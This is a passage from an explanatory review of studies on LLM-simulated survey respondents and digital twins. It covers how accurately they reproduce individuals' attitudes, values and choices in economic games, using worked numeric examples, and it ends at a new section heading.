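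The Taiwanese simulations kept much more variety than those in Singapore. The two sets used different models and questions, but the Taiwanese simulations were also given each person's answers to related questions and the overall distribution of answers to the target questions. Either kind of information could have helped, and the study does not separate their effects. Even with both, the simulations preserved less than half of the spread in people's answers about whether it would be good to have a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections.

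Imam's fine-tuned European model was given a country's overall answers and predicted the direction in which a group differed from them. It was right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on the groups' past differences. Two versions of Claude Opus did about as well as Imam's model. On a separate set of questions, the total variation distance between Imam's model's predictions and the real results was 0.045, 12% lower than the statistical model's.

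These are good results, but using the national figure for every group gave a distance of 0.056, so the model improved on that by about one answer in 100. On most of these questions, a group's answers are close to the national ones, so knowing the national result accounts for most of the accuracy. Ratto's models did not start from national results, and they did worse than the survey average.

### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

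Researchers can also correct a silicon sample after producing it, by asking a small number of real people the same question. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

corrected estimate = simulated average + (human average − simulated average for the same people)

Suppose 70% of 10,000 simulated people agree with a statement. Researchers then ask 100 real people and simulate those same 100 people. Of the real people, 55% agree, compared with 68% of their simulations. Because the simulations overestimated agreement by 13 points in this group, the researchers subtract 13 points from 70% and estimate that 57% of the population agrees.

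In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. They compared four ways of producing simulated answers, two of them with fine-tuning. Without correction, the average error ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value. The average error fell to between 3% and 5% when they used 100 human answers and a version of the method that gives less weight to unhelpful simulations.

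The 100 people contributed most of this improvement. Krsteski and colleagues calculated that, in the best case, combining the simulations with 100 human answers was as precise as having 114 human answers. The average gain for each way of producing answers was between 1% and 7%. Giving the simulations full weight made the estimates less precise than using the human answers alone.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain why the gains can be so small. Human answers can correct an error in the simulated average, but they cannot make up for simulations that lack information about which people hold which views.

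Like fine-tuning, the method also needs real people who can already answer the question, such as nurses who have had a first child.

### What an accurate average says about values

Suppose a future silicon sample estimated group averages perfectly, and researchers knew only that Ines was a Spanish woman in her thirties. Her group's average would be a sensible first guess about her answer. But an average of 6 on the ten-point divorce scale could mean that everyone chose 6, or that half chose 2 and half chose 10, so that no one's answer matched the average.

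Simulations can also match survey results for a category of people yet show no diversity within it, as Recht (2026) points out in *Frontiers in Making up People*. This may not matter for predicting a total, such as an election result, but it matters a great deal for learning about a person whose values differ from those of her group, because answers like hers are the most likely to be missing from the simulation.

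Even a complete and accurate distribution of answers would describe only the attitudes people state, not their reasons for holding them. One person may accept divorce because she values independence, and another because she wants to protect children from unhappy marriages. Averages for separate questions also do not show how people rank what they care about. If 90% of nurses say that family is very important to them and 90% say the same of their work, at least 80% say both, but the averages do not show which of the two those nurses would give up if they had to choose.

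## Do twins built from one person's data predict that person or the average person?

A digital twin is supposed to predict how one particular person would answer, which a group average leaves out. A good twin therefore has to be more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, and researchers who have tested twins disagree about how much more accurate they are.

### What "85% as accurate" means

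The best-known claim for twins comes from the first version of the interview study described earlier, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The study reported that twins built with GPT-4o from two-hour interviews reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The twins matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, and the participants repeated 81.25% of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.85. This adjusts for answers that people change for no lasting reason, such as misreading the question or being undecided, because it would be unfair to expect a twin to predict those changes.

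However, always giving the most common answer scores about 0.75 on this scale in the 2026 revision of the study (59.3 ÷ 79.5), so only scores above that can show whether a twin distinguishes one person from another.

A twin can score above 1, so a score of 1 does not mean that it is perfect. Suppose Ines would answer "yes" to a question on 80% of days and "no" on the rest. If researchers ask her on two separate days, her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A twin that always answers "yes" will be right 80% of the time, which gives it a normalised accuracy of 1.18 (0.8 / 0.68). This happens because chance variation affects both of Ines's answers in a retest, but only one answer when she is compared with a twin that never changes its prediction.

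### The revised results

The revision used Claude Opus 5.5 and a harder test, which left out questions that nearly duplicated ones in the interview. The new interview twins were right 69.4% of the time on the remaining 150 questions, and would have been right 72.4% of the time on all 177.

The last column of this table scores each method on a scale where 0% means doing only as well as always giving the most common answer and 100% means matching the participants' own consistency.

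| Method | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Progress from commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Twin given demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.77 | 5% |
| Twin given survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Twin given both | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

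Park and colleagues divide each person's scores before averaging them, so their normalised figures differ slightly from those one gets by dividing the averages.

On the normalised scale, the demographic twins look about five sixths as good as the richest ones (0.77 and 0.92). The last column shows the difference more clearly. Twins built from demographic facts predict almost no better than guessing the most common answer, while twins built from an interview and a survey cover about two thirds of the distance from that guess to the person's own consistency. That is a substantial improvement, and it didn't require other participants' answers to the target questions.

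The study also tested personality, using a 44-item questionnaire that measures the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each participant, Park and colleagues correlated the person's five trait scores with the twin's. The average correlation was 0.73 for twins built from demographic facts, 0.83 for twins built from the interview and 0.86 for twins built from both the interview and the survey. When participants retook the questionnaire, the average correlation between their first and second scores was 0.95.

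The figure of 0.73 is less impressive than it sounds, because many people rate themselves higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a typical profile will correlate well with most people's real ones. The size of the errors is more informative. Traits are scored from 1 to 5, and giving every participant the sample's average scores produces an average error of 0.65 points, the same as the demographic twins' error. The twins' error fell to 0.57 with the interview and 0.47 with both sources, compared with 0.30 for the participants' own retest. The error with both sources was therefore about halfway between the error from using average scores and the retest error.

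Park and colleagues also checked whether richer personas reduce the known faults of silicon samples. For eight measures of distortion, they calculated how much of the gap between demographic twins and real people closed when the model received both the interview and the survey answers. For example, the spread of the twins' answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 times the human spread, which closed 57% of the gap. The median across the eight measures was 53.5%. The gap closed by 46% to 64% on seven of them, including the exaggeration of experimental effects, but hyper-rationality in the economic games did not improve.

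Even in twins built from the richest data, political and social attitudes followed ideology more closely than they do in real people, a distortion that matters especially for values. The average correlation was 0.26 for real people, 0.57 for the demographic twins and 0.38 for the twins with the richest data. A liberal's twin is thus still likely to hold more of the standard liberal opinions than the liberal does.

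Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour. They collected the data and did the initial analysis before founding it, but made the revisions afterwards.

### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular news article, likelihood of applying for a job and attitudes to hiring by algorithm. They registered the studies in advance and included many new materials that the model could not have learned from published work. They then asked each participant's twin, usually built with GPT-4.1, the same questions.

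Their measure of accuracy gives credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the person's and the twin's answers ÷ length of the scale)

If Ines answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.83. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, across everyone who answered it. This shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

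| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record improved accuracy over demographic facts by 0.002, or about a hundredth of a step on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. Compared with a model that had no information about the person, the gain was less than a tenth of a step. The correlations improved more, but 0.197 is still weak. (The correlation without personal information is above zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question.)

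Correlation can rise without much change in accuracy. When participants rated how little control they felt they had, using the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Suppose two people rate themselves 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the second set of twins puts the two people in the right order. Such twins could help a researcher find out who feels less in control than others, even if each predicted rating is wrong.

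Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation, in which twins resemble one another too closely. Their answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The second is stereotyping, or relying too heavily on demographic facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed by an average of 0.25 from those of the people they represented, but by only 0.18 from those of a model with no personal information and 0.13 from those of demographic twins. Part of this difference is unavoidable because even an excellent twin could not match the chance variation in human answers.

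The third distortion, representation bias, is uneven accuracy across groups. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious attendance. The fourth is a set of ideological biases, with the twins' answers expressing more trust in other people and more comfort with technology than the participants' own. The fifth, hyper-rationality, includes correctly answering factual questions that the real person would get wrong.

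The correlations were lower for political outcomes and for questions on which one answer is more socially acceptable than another. Both are common in research on values. People may want to look good when asked about something like helping a relative, and the twins seemed to lean towards the respectable answer even more than the people did.

Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among others. GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero gave the best overall results, raising the correlation to 0.232.

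To find out whether the records were limiting the twins' accuracy, the researchers trained a conventional statistical program on the same records, separately for each outcome. Unlike the twins, this program learned from other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. It needed about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650 its correlation stayed below 0.29. The records seem to reveal little about these outcomes, so the twins' correlation of about 0.2 is better than it first appears, but it is still far too low for a twin to stand in for its person.

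### Dividing an answer into its parts

These measures still mix several reasons why people answer differently. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separates them by dividing each answer into four parts. The method needs people who have answered the same questions twice.

Suppose three people rate their agreement with three statements from 0 to 10, then rate it again four weeks later. The numbers here are invented. Each cell gives the earlier answer followed by the later one.

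| | Family should come before work | Divorce can be justified | Taxes should rise to pay for hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10, 8 | 3, 5 | 8, 8 |
| Omar | 4, 6 | 6, 6 | 8, 6 |
| Beth | 7, 7 | 6, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Item mean | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The item means here are the same on both occasions. Ines's first answer about family is 10, which is 3 points above the item mean of 7.

Some of the deviation is noise, the part that changes from one occasion to the next. Ines's two answers about family average 9, so 1 of the 3 points is noise and the other 2 are stable signal.

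The stable signal has two parts. Averaged over both occasions, Ines's answers are 9, 4 and 8, which differ from the item means by +2, −1 and +2. The average of these differences is +1. This is her person signal, a general tendency to give higher answers than other people. Whatever remains on each question is her person-by-item signal. Her first set of answers therefore breaks down as follows:

| Statement | Answer | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise |
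|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family before work | 10 | 7 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Divorce | 3 | 5 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Taxes for hospitals | 8 | 6 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The last four numbers in each row add up to the answer. With real data, Ahn and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate the size of each part, because two answers are too few to separate one person's signal from noise exactly.

One would expect Ines's values to appear in the person-by-item signal. Her person signal of +1 might only mean that she tends to agree with things. Her person-by-item signal of −2 on divorce shows that she is less accepting of it than one would expect from her other answers.

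Predictions can score well without reflecting any of this. A program that predicted the item means of 7, 5 and 6 for all three people would be off by 2 points on average in the first round, which is a score of 0.80 on the mega-study's accuracy measure.

### How much of the person the twins recover

Ahn and colleagues applied this analysis to simulations from four earlier projects: the mega-study, the survey behind Twin-2K-500, Argyle and colleagues' simulation of an American election survey, and the collection of 210 experiments used to train SOCRATES. In all four, predicting the average of other people's answers was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In the mega-study, the average scored 76.9 and the twins scored 75.8.

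A researcher with a new question could not use that average, because finding it requires asking people. The comparison still shows that a prediction method can score high accuracy without any information about the individual. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on simulated people and found only six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None of the six reported how accurate the item mean would have been.

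Next, Ahn and colleagues removed the item means from both the human and the simulated answers. They then squared the correlation between the predicted and actual deviations that remained, which gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for. This share was 4.4% in the mega-study, 5.3% in Twin-2K-500, 10.8% in the election survey and 1.8% in the experiments. These small percentages do reflect some information about individuals, because the 4.4% fell to almost nothing when they paired each mega-study participant with another participant's twin.

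If most of the deviation were noise, no twin could do much better. Ahn and colleagues could check this because the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered the relevant questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. They found that 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable, with 6.4 percentage points from the person signal and 54.8 from the person-by-item signal. Most of the stable differences between people's answers are therefore specific to the question.

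The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the much larger person-by-item signal. The participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, rather than 100%, because those answers also contained noise.

The twins recovered about one-tenth of the person-by-item signal on average, but the share differed greatly between types of question. On ten questions about support for policies, the signal made up 55.7% of the variation in deviations, and the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points, or about a quarter of it. On 29 other questions, the signal was nearly as large, at 49.7%, but the twins recovered only 0.4 points, less than a hundredth of it. The records may have contained more information relevant to the policy questions, or the model may have made better use of the information they contained, but Ahn and colleagues'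 comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some evidence suggests that the model did not use all the useful information in the records. Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression, a standard statistical method for combining many clues, on the same records. It accounted for 9.0% of the variation in deviations in the mega-study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, about two to three times as much as the twins did. Like Peng and colleagues' statistical program, it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to each question, so Ahn and colleagues treat it as a reference rather than a direct competitor. But 15.4% is only about a quarter of the 61.2% of variation that was stable. Much of what was distinctive about these people may have been missing from their records, or present only in a form that such a method could not use.

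Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier answers, with disappointing results. The typical spread of the twins' answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. The twins differed more from one another, which would look like an improvement to a researcher who checked only the spread, but the new differences mostly did not match those between the real people.

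### Why the studies reach different verdicts

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate correlations. Park and colleagues calculate their headline personality figures by comparing five scores within each person, whereas Peng and colleagues compare many people on one outcome. In the invented example, predicting the item means gives a correlation of 0.97 across Ines's first three answers, although the prediction contains nothing about her. For Omar, whose answers fall in a less usual order, the correlation is −0.5. On any one statement, the same prediction cannot distinguish between the three people because it is identical for all of them.

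The interview twins' results depend heavily on how the correlation is calculated. Their personality correlation is 0.83 within each person but 0.56 across people, against a retest figure of 0.86. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed Toubia and colleagues' original evaluation of the Twin-2K-500 twins and found a normalised accuracy of 0.89. Predicting each item's mean answer for everyone scored higher, at 0.93.

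The method of calculation doesn't explain the whole difference, since 0.56 is still much higher than the mega-study's 0.20. Part of the rest probably comes from overlap between the model's input and what it has to predict. Peng and colleagues raised this problem with the 2024 interview study, pointing out that nobody outside the project could tell how far the transcripts already answered the test questions. The revision addressed much of this by removing the near-duplicates and measuring what remained.

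The survey-based twins in the revision had more closely related information to work from. Park and colleagues withheld only the answers that the twin had to predict, so when predicting someone's view of sex before marriage, for instance, the model could read the same person's view of sex between young teenagers. In an earlier, stricter test with GPT-4o, the researchers withheld every answer in the same category as the target question for 100 participants, and normalised accuracy was 0.76. When they withheld only the target answers, GPT-4o's survey-based twins scored 0.82. The comparison is rough because the two tests also differed in their participants and in some of the questions and data used, but the lower score in the stricter test is what one would expect if accuracy depends heavily on closely related answers.

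The mega-study participants, by contrast, had given the information in their records before the new studies existed. A record of someone's personality, reasoning and economic preferences might be of little use in predicting whether that person would share a particular article.

Overlap also helps to explain why fine-tuning worked for Park and colleagues but not in Ahn and colleagues' comparisons. Park and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on new people but familiar questions. The experiments used for SOCRATES allow a test on unfamiliar questions. One version of SOCRATES accounted for 7.6% of the variation in deviations in the studies it was trained on, but only 0.7% in new studies. An ordinary model without that training accounted for 1.8% in the new studies.

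There is only weak evidence that a newer model explains the better results of the revised interview study. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of the interview twins from 65.6% to 69.4% and that of the demographic twins from 56.2% to 60.4%, so the benefit of having the interview stayed at about nine percentage points. The newer model was better at answering survey questions in general, but it did not get noticeably more out of the interviews. With GPT-4o, the demographic twins had done worse than always giving the most common answer. Neither the mega-study nor Ahn and colleagues' analysis tested twins built with Claude Opus 5.5, so their figures may understate what current models can do on unfamiliar questions.

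### The person, the default or the stereotype

Park and colleagues also tested directly whether their twins resembled the person more than the model's default answers. For 200 participants, they ran Claude Opus 5.5 with no personal information and compared this generic simulation with the twins. The demographic twins agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time, much as Peng and colleagues had found. Twins built with the interview and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). When these twins differed from the generic simulation, they matched the person about two thirds of the time.

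Comparing the twins with the demographic twins is more demanding, because it tests whether the model has replaced the individual with a typical member of the same group. The richest twins agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the demographic twin 69% of the time. The twins built from interviews alone agreed slightly more often with the demographic twin (72%) than with the person (69%). When the participants answered again two weeks later, only 60% of their answers agreed with the demographic twin's, so even the richest twins were closer to the stereotype than the people themselves were.

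Richer data also made accuracy more even across most groups. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted education levels fell from 6.9 percentage points for the demographic twins to 2.7 for the twins built from the richest data. For religious attendance, the gap grew slightly, from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

Together, the studies suggest that a twin can predict the person rather than just the average person, but mainly on questions close to the material it was built from. On questions less like that material, the twins tested so far have mostly given answers near the average, shifted slightly toward the person's own.

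For values, the results on social and moral attitudes are the most relevant. Park and colleagues scored these with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Always giving the most common answer scores 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. On social and moral attitudes, the participants scored 0.62 when retested. The twins scored 0.16 with demographic facts, 0.27 with the interview, 0.37 with survey answers, and 0.40 with the interview and survey answers together. On facts and behaviour, the interview did better than the survey answers, scoring 0.46 against 0.33. A two-hour account of Ines's life would probably help a model more with her circumstances than with her moral views. Her answers about marriage and abortion would be more useful for predicting her answer about divorce.

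## Do the answers show values or only stated attitudes?

Ines's answers about marriage and abortion may help a twin predict her answer about divorce, but all three are things she says. Researchers give twins mainly self-reports about a person and mostly score them on further self-reports. A twin could therefore score well without representing what guides the person's choices.

Suppose Ines thinks of herself as generous and says so in her interview and on every questionnaire, but rarely gives anything away. A twin that repeats her description will match her answers. Retesting her two weeks later won't reveal the problem, because she will describe herself the same way again. Park and colleagues make a related point, suggesting that survey answers may have been so useful for predicting attitudes because this was "like predicting like". Situations in which people have to give something up would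 be a harder test.

### Five games played for money

Park and colleagues' economic games are the most direct test of this kind. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split $5 with another, who has no say. In the trust game, the first player has $3 and can send any part of it to a second player. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Participants played both roles in the trust game, and each role counts as one of the five games.

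In the public goods game, four players have $4 each and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers double and split equally. Each dollar contributed is worth two dollars to the group but returns only 50 cents to the contributor. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn $6 each if both cooperate and $4 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets $2 and the other gets $8. Participants knew that one of the games, chosen at random, would determine a bonus of up to about $10.

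Park and colleagues put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.2 in the dictator game would be $1.

| Source of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Twin given interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Twin given the interview | 0.28 |
| The sample's average choice in each game | 0.28 |
| Twin given demographic facts | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned model given demographic facts | 0.25 |
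| Participants' own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

The differences between the types of twin were small enough to be due to chance. None of the twins was clearly more accurate than predicting the sample's average choice for everyone, and the fine-tuned model got its lower error by predicting the same five choices for every participant. A low average error on these games is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell a generous person from a selfish one.

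A better measure is the correlation, within each game, between what people chose and what their twins chose. Averaged over the five games, it was 0.04 for the demographic twins and 0.11 for the twins with interview and survey answers. The self-reports helped a little, although the average error doesn't show it. But participants' own choices the first and second time they played correlated at 0.44, four times the figure for the twins with interview and survey answers. On survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation between those twins and participants was 0.64, compared with 0.76 between participants' own answers on test and retest. The games and the survey use different kinds of correlation, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

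Part of the explanation is that the interviews rarely covered anything like these games. But participants had talked for two hours about their families, money, work and what they valued most, and this did very little to help the model predict who would share a few dollars with a stranger. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and the values they express, but not how these translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

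### Are the twins too rational?

Park and colleagues also used the games to measure hyper-rationality, the tendency of simulated people to act closer to the textbook rational choice than real people do. The rational choice here is the one that earns the player the most money. In four of the games, that means giving nothing, returning nothing, contributing nothing and refusing to cooperate. But in the trust game, the first player's best choice was to send everything, because second players returned 47% of the tripled sum on average, and anything above a third gives the first player a profit.

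For each game, the researchers calculated how much closer the twins' average choice was to the money-maximising choice than the participants' average. They counted a game as zero if the twins' average was further away, and averaged the results across the five games. Richer data made no difference to the score, which was 0.042 for the demographic twins and 0.043 for the twins with the richest data. The participants' own choices when they played again scored 0.013.

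The averages for three of the games suggest that the name is somewhat misleading:

| Average choice | Participants | Model given no personal information | Twins given demographic facts | Twins given interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money sent in the trust game | 68% | 50% | 54% | 52% |
| Share contributed to the common pot | 74% | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 64% | 100% | 98% | 70% |

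In the trust game, the twins sent less than the participants, which was a worse choice financially. In the prisoner's dilemma, the demographic twins nearly always cooperated, while the twins with the richest data cooperated only slightly more often than the participants. In the public goods game, the twins with the richest data contributed 18 percentage points less than the participants. Averaged over five games, that gap accounts for about 0.036 of the total hyper-rationality score of 0.043.

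The twins' choices seem to reflect a default in the model more than calculated self-interest. With no information about the person, the model sent half the money and contributed half. Adding an interview and survey answers hardly changed either average, though it brought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma much closer to the human rate. After fine-tuning on interviews, surveys and other people's choices, the model erred in the opposite direction, sending and contributing 90%.

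### Biases that people have and twins lack

Zhang and Ma found clearer signs of excessive rationality in 16 classic experiments on judgement and decision-making. They compared the twins' results with those of the real people the twins represented. The twins reproduced five human biases with Gemma-4-31B-it, six or seven with four other models, and 11 with DeepSeek V4-Flash.

Some of these failures have little to do with values. In one task, the experimenters gave people an arbitrary number before asking how many countries there are in Africa, to pull their guesses towards that number. Twins built with Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In another task, the best strategy was to predict the more likely of two outcomes every time. All the models chose it, compared with 30% of the people. A twin that is better at geography or probability than Ines is a poor copy of her,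 but it might still reproduce her priorities.

The vaccine problem is more relevant to values. It tests for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. In the usual version, the vaccine carries a smaller risk than the disease. Zhang and Ma report that roughly 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine. Between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused it, depending on the model.

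Refusing might be a simple mistake about risk, or it might express the conviction that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, which some moral philosophers defend. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. If the second is, the twins lost a moral priority that many people have, because nearly all the twins compared the risks and chose the smaller one.

When the vaccine problem required weighing one harm against another, the twins could not reproduce even what people said they would do. The people only imagined the decision, so a gap between words and deeds does not explain this failure. Zhang and Ma suggest that training an assistant to give correct and helpful answers may suppress more intuitive ones. They did not test this, which would require comparing the same models before and after such training.

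### Where twins do pick up individual differences

Ahn and colleagues analysed a larger set of tasks from the Twin-2K-500 survey, which included the experiments that Zhang and Ma used. As described earlier, the twins recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific signal on ten questions about support for policies, but almost none on 29 others.

Political views may be easier to predict because they come in familiar combinations. Once a model has placed someone on the left or the right, it can reasonably guess their view on a minimum wage or a carbon tax without representing why they hold it. Ines might support higher taxes for hospitals because she has watched patients wait in corridors, while a colleague supports them out of loyalty to a party, and the same prediction would be right for both.

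This comparison is limited evidence about values, because many of the 29 other questions concern probabilities, risks and other judgements that don't reveal much about what someone cares about. But it does show that the individual differences these twins captured were mostly differences in one kind of stated attitude.

### Can a fixed description show how a person responds to different situations?

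Ines may behave differently with her manager from how she behaves with her parents, without having changed her values in between. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that most simulated people cannot capture this, because the persona stays the same in every situation. They divide the causes of behaviour into three parts, plus noise:

behaviour = f(stable traits, active identity, situation) + noise

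The stable traits include demographic facts, habits, dispositions and values. The active identity is the role that a situation brings out, along with its norms. Harry and Feng take this idea from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton. The situation is all the other circumstances, and f is whatever process turns the three into behaviour. When the manager asks Ines to take an extra shift, the request may bring out her identity as a nurse who doesn't let a ward down, while a call from her mother may bring out her identity as a daughter. Variation in behaviour across a population then has three sources: stable differences between people, differences within each person across identities and situations, and noise.

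Harry and Feng's main claim is about one part of the variation within people. Suppose Ines and Omar each rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to give up a free day, first for a manager and then for a relative.

| | For a manager | For a relative | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Omar | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Situation's average | 7 | 5 | 6 |

To isolate the way a particular person responds to a particular situation, they calculate:

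residual = answer − person's average − situation's average + overall average

For Ines and her manager, this is 9 − 6 − 7 + 6 = 2. She is two points more willing than one would expect from her general willingness and from how people respond to managers. Part of this residual may be typical of people like her. If conscientious nurses usually have a residual of 1, the other point is Ines's own. Harry and Feng call that last part the person-specific deviation, and they try to prove that a fixed persona cannot capture it.

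The proof has two steps. First, with a fixed persona, a simulated answer depends only on the persona, the situation and random variation in the model's output. Subtracting the averages introduces no other dependence, so the simulated residual depends on the same three things. The second step assumes that neither the persona nor the situations in which researchers observe the person contain information about the person-specific deviation beyond what the person's demographics and general type provide. It also needs the technical condition that the persona and the situation are independent of each other once these facts are given. The covariance between the simulated residual and the person-specific deviation is then exactly zero, so any success must come from matching how people of that type respond.

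The proof depends mainly on the first assumption. It is reasonable for a short demographic profile, but Harry and Feng acknowledge that it is weaker for an interview transcript. Ines might tell an interviewer, "I can refuse anyone except my manager." That sentence is fixed, but it describes how her behaviour varies between situations. A fixed persona can therefore contain person-specific responses if somebody has recorded them. The proof rules out recovering them only from a persona that has no trace of them.

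Harry and Feng also allow for small violations of the assumptions:

|covariance| ≤ 4M² × √((ε₁ + ε₂) / 2)

Here M is the largest possible size of the residuals and deviations, ε₁ measures how much the persona reveals about the deviation, and ε₂ measures how much the situation reveals. If both ε₁ and ε₂ are zero, so is the covariance, but the limit weakens quickly as they grow. The covariance can never exceed M² anyway, so the formula excludes nothing once ε₁ + ε₂ reaches 0.125, less than a fifth of the information in one coin toss. A two-hour interview could easily reveal that much.

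Their proposed alternative stores a set of possible identities for each person. In each situation, a separate step chooses one, and the model acts it out. But this step uses only the situation and stored facts about the person. If those facts include nothing about Ines's particular response to her manager, choosing an identity won't provide that information. The alternative would then seem to have the same limit, although giving the model an explicit role might still help it use the information it has.

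### How the alternative performed

Harry and Feng tested both designs on 1,667 Reddit users, each with three posts from different forums. A text-analysis program had scored the posts for personality traits. The researchers measured how much of the variation lay between users and how well the simulations matched each user's person-specific deviations.

| | Variation between people | Correlation with person-specific deviations |
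|---|---|---|
| Real users | 1% | – |
| Fixed persona | 91% | 0.026 |
| Fixed persona, with the forum named | 80% | 0.025 |
| Identity chosen for each forum | 29% | 0.004 |

The fixed personas made people far too consistent, and the alternative came closer to the real figure. But the alternative's average of 29% makes it look better than it was for most traits, because the result was almost exactly right for extraversion but between 49% and 59% for three of the other four. Person-specific signal was close to zero for every design, though the test could not reliably detect correlations below about 0.04. Three posts are very little evidence of someone's personality, so some of the real users' apparent inconsistency is probably measurement error.

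The second test used a published survey of 829 Black adults in the United States, who had rated advertisements for a clinical trial. People who trusted the health system and people who distrusted it both responded less favourably to an advertisement about managing blood pressure than people who were neutral. The published results include six figures for this pattern, all in the same direction. Guessing would match the direction of three on average. A fixed persona matched five, but matched none after one sentence naming the advertisement's theme was added. The alternative matched two.

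The fixed persona's five matches are weak evidence because one sentence reversed them. The alternative reproduced the general effect of trust, and its ratings changed in the expected direction when the researchers switched the active identity. The hard part was choosing the right identity for each person and situation. Harry and Feng wrote the possible identities by hand, using earlier research, and had to revise their method of choosing between them several times before it passed their own checks.

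### What these tests leave out

The games measure generosity, trust and cooperation with strangers when a few dollars are at stake. They don't measure religious faith, loyalty to a friend or care for a sick parent. They therefore give good reason to doubt that a twin can predict how someone will treat strangers when money is involved, but much less reason to doubt its predictions about that person's faith or family. In a subset of 200 participants, only 53% of people's choices were the same two weeks later, while the twins with the richest data repeated 87% of theirs. Some of the choices the twins failed to predict therefore didn't reflect a settled priority.

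People can also describe some of their values quite well. A woman who explains why she moved home to look after her father may reveal more about her priorities than she would by dividing $5. In Park and colleagues' earlier analysis with GPT-4o, simulated and real answers correlated at 0.75 both for how often people prayed and for how often they attended religious services, and at only 0.24 for whether most people can be trusted. The religious answers are still self-reports, but they describe conduct repeated over years, which is better evidence of a value than agreement with a single statement.

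Researchers could also collect more relevant information. Park and colleagues propose measuring social value orientation, the weight people give to others' interests compared with their own, through imaginary decisions about dividing money. They cite research in which the chance to gain a good reputation increased generosity most among relatively self-interested people. Two people might therefore give the same amount in public but different amounts in private, and this measure could help a twin distinguish them. It would probably also improve predictions of the dictator game, but this might be another case of predicting behavior from a very similar task, since one divides imaginary money and the other real money. Predicting whether Ines would cover a colleague's shift without pay would be a more convincing test.

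They also suggest adding records of what people do, and point to earlier work in which a model used records of people's everyday computer use, collected with their consent, to predict their later behaviour. For Ines, a hospital's shift records might show that she nearly always accepts extra work, even when it means missing a family visit. A twin with those records could predict quite accurately whether she will accept the next shift without representing whether she does so to pay for her father's care or because she can't refuse her manager. Either reason would lead her to the same choice while her circumstances stay the same. If her father recovered, she would probably stop taking the extra shifts if she had been doing it to pay for his care, but continue if she couldn't refuse her manager.

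## Do simulated people change their views as real people do?

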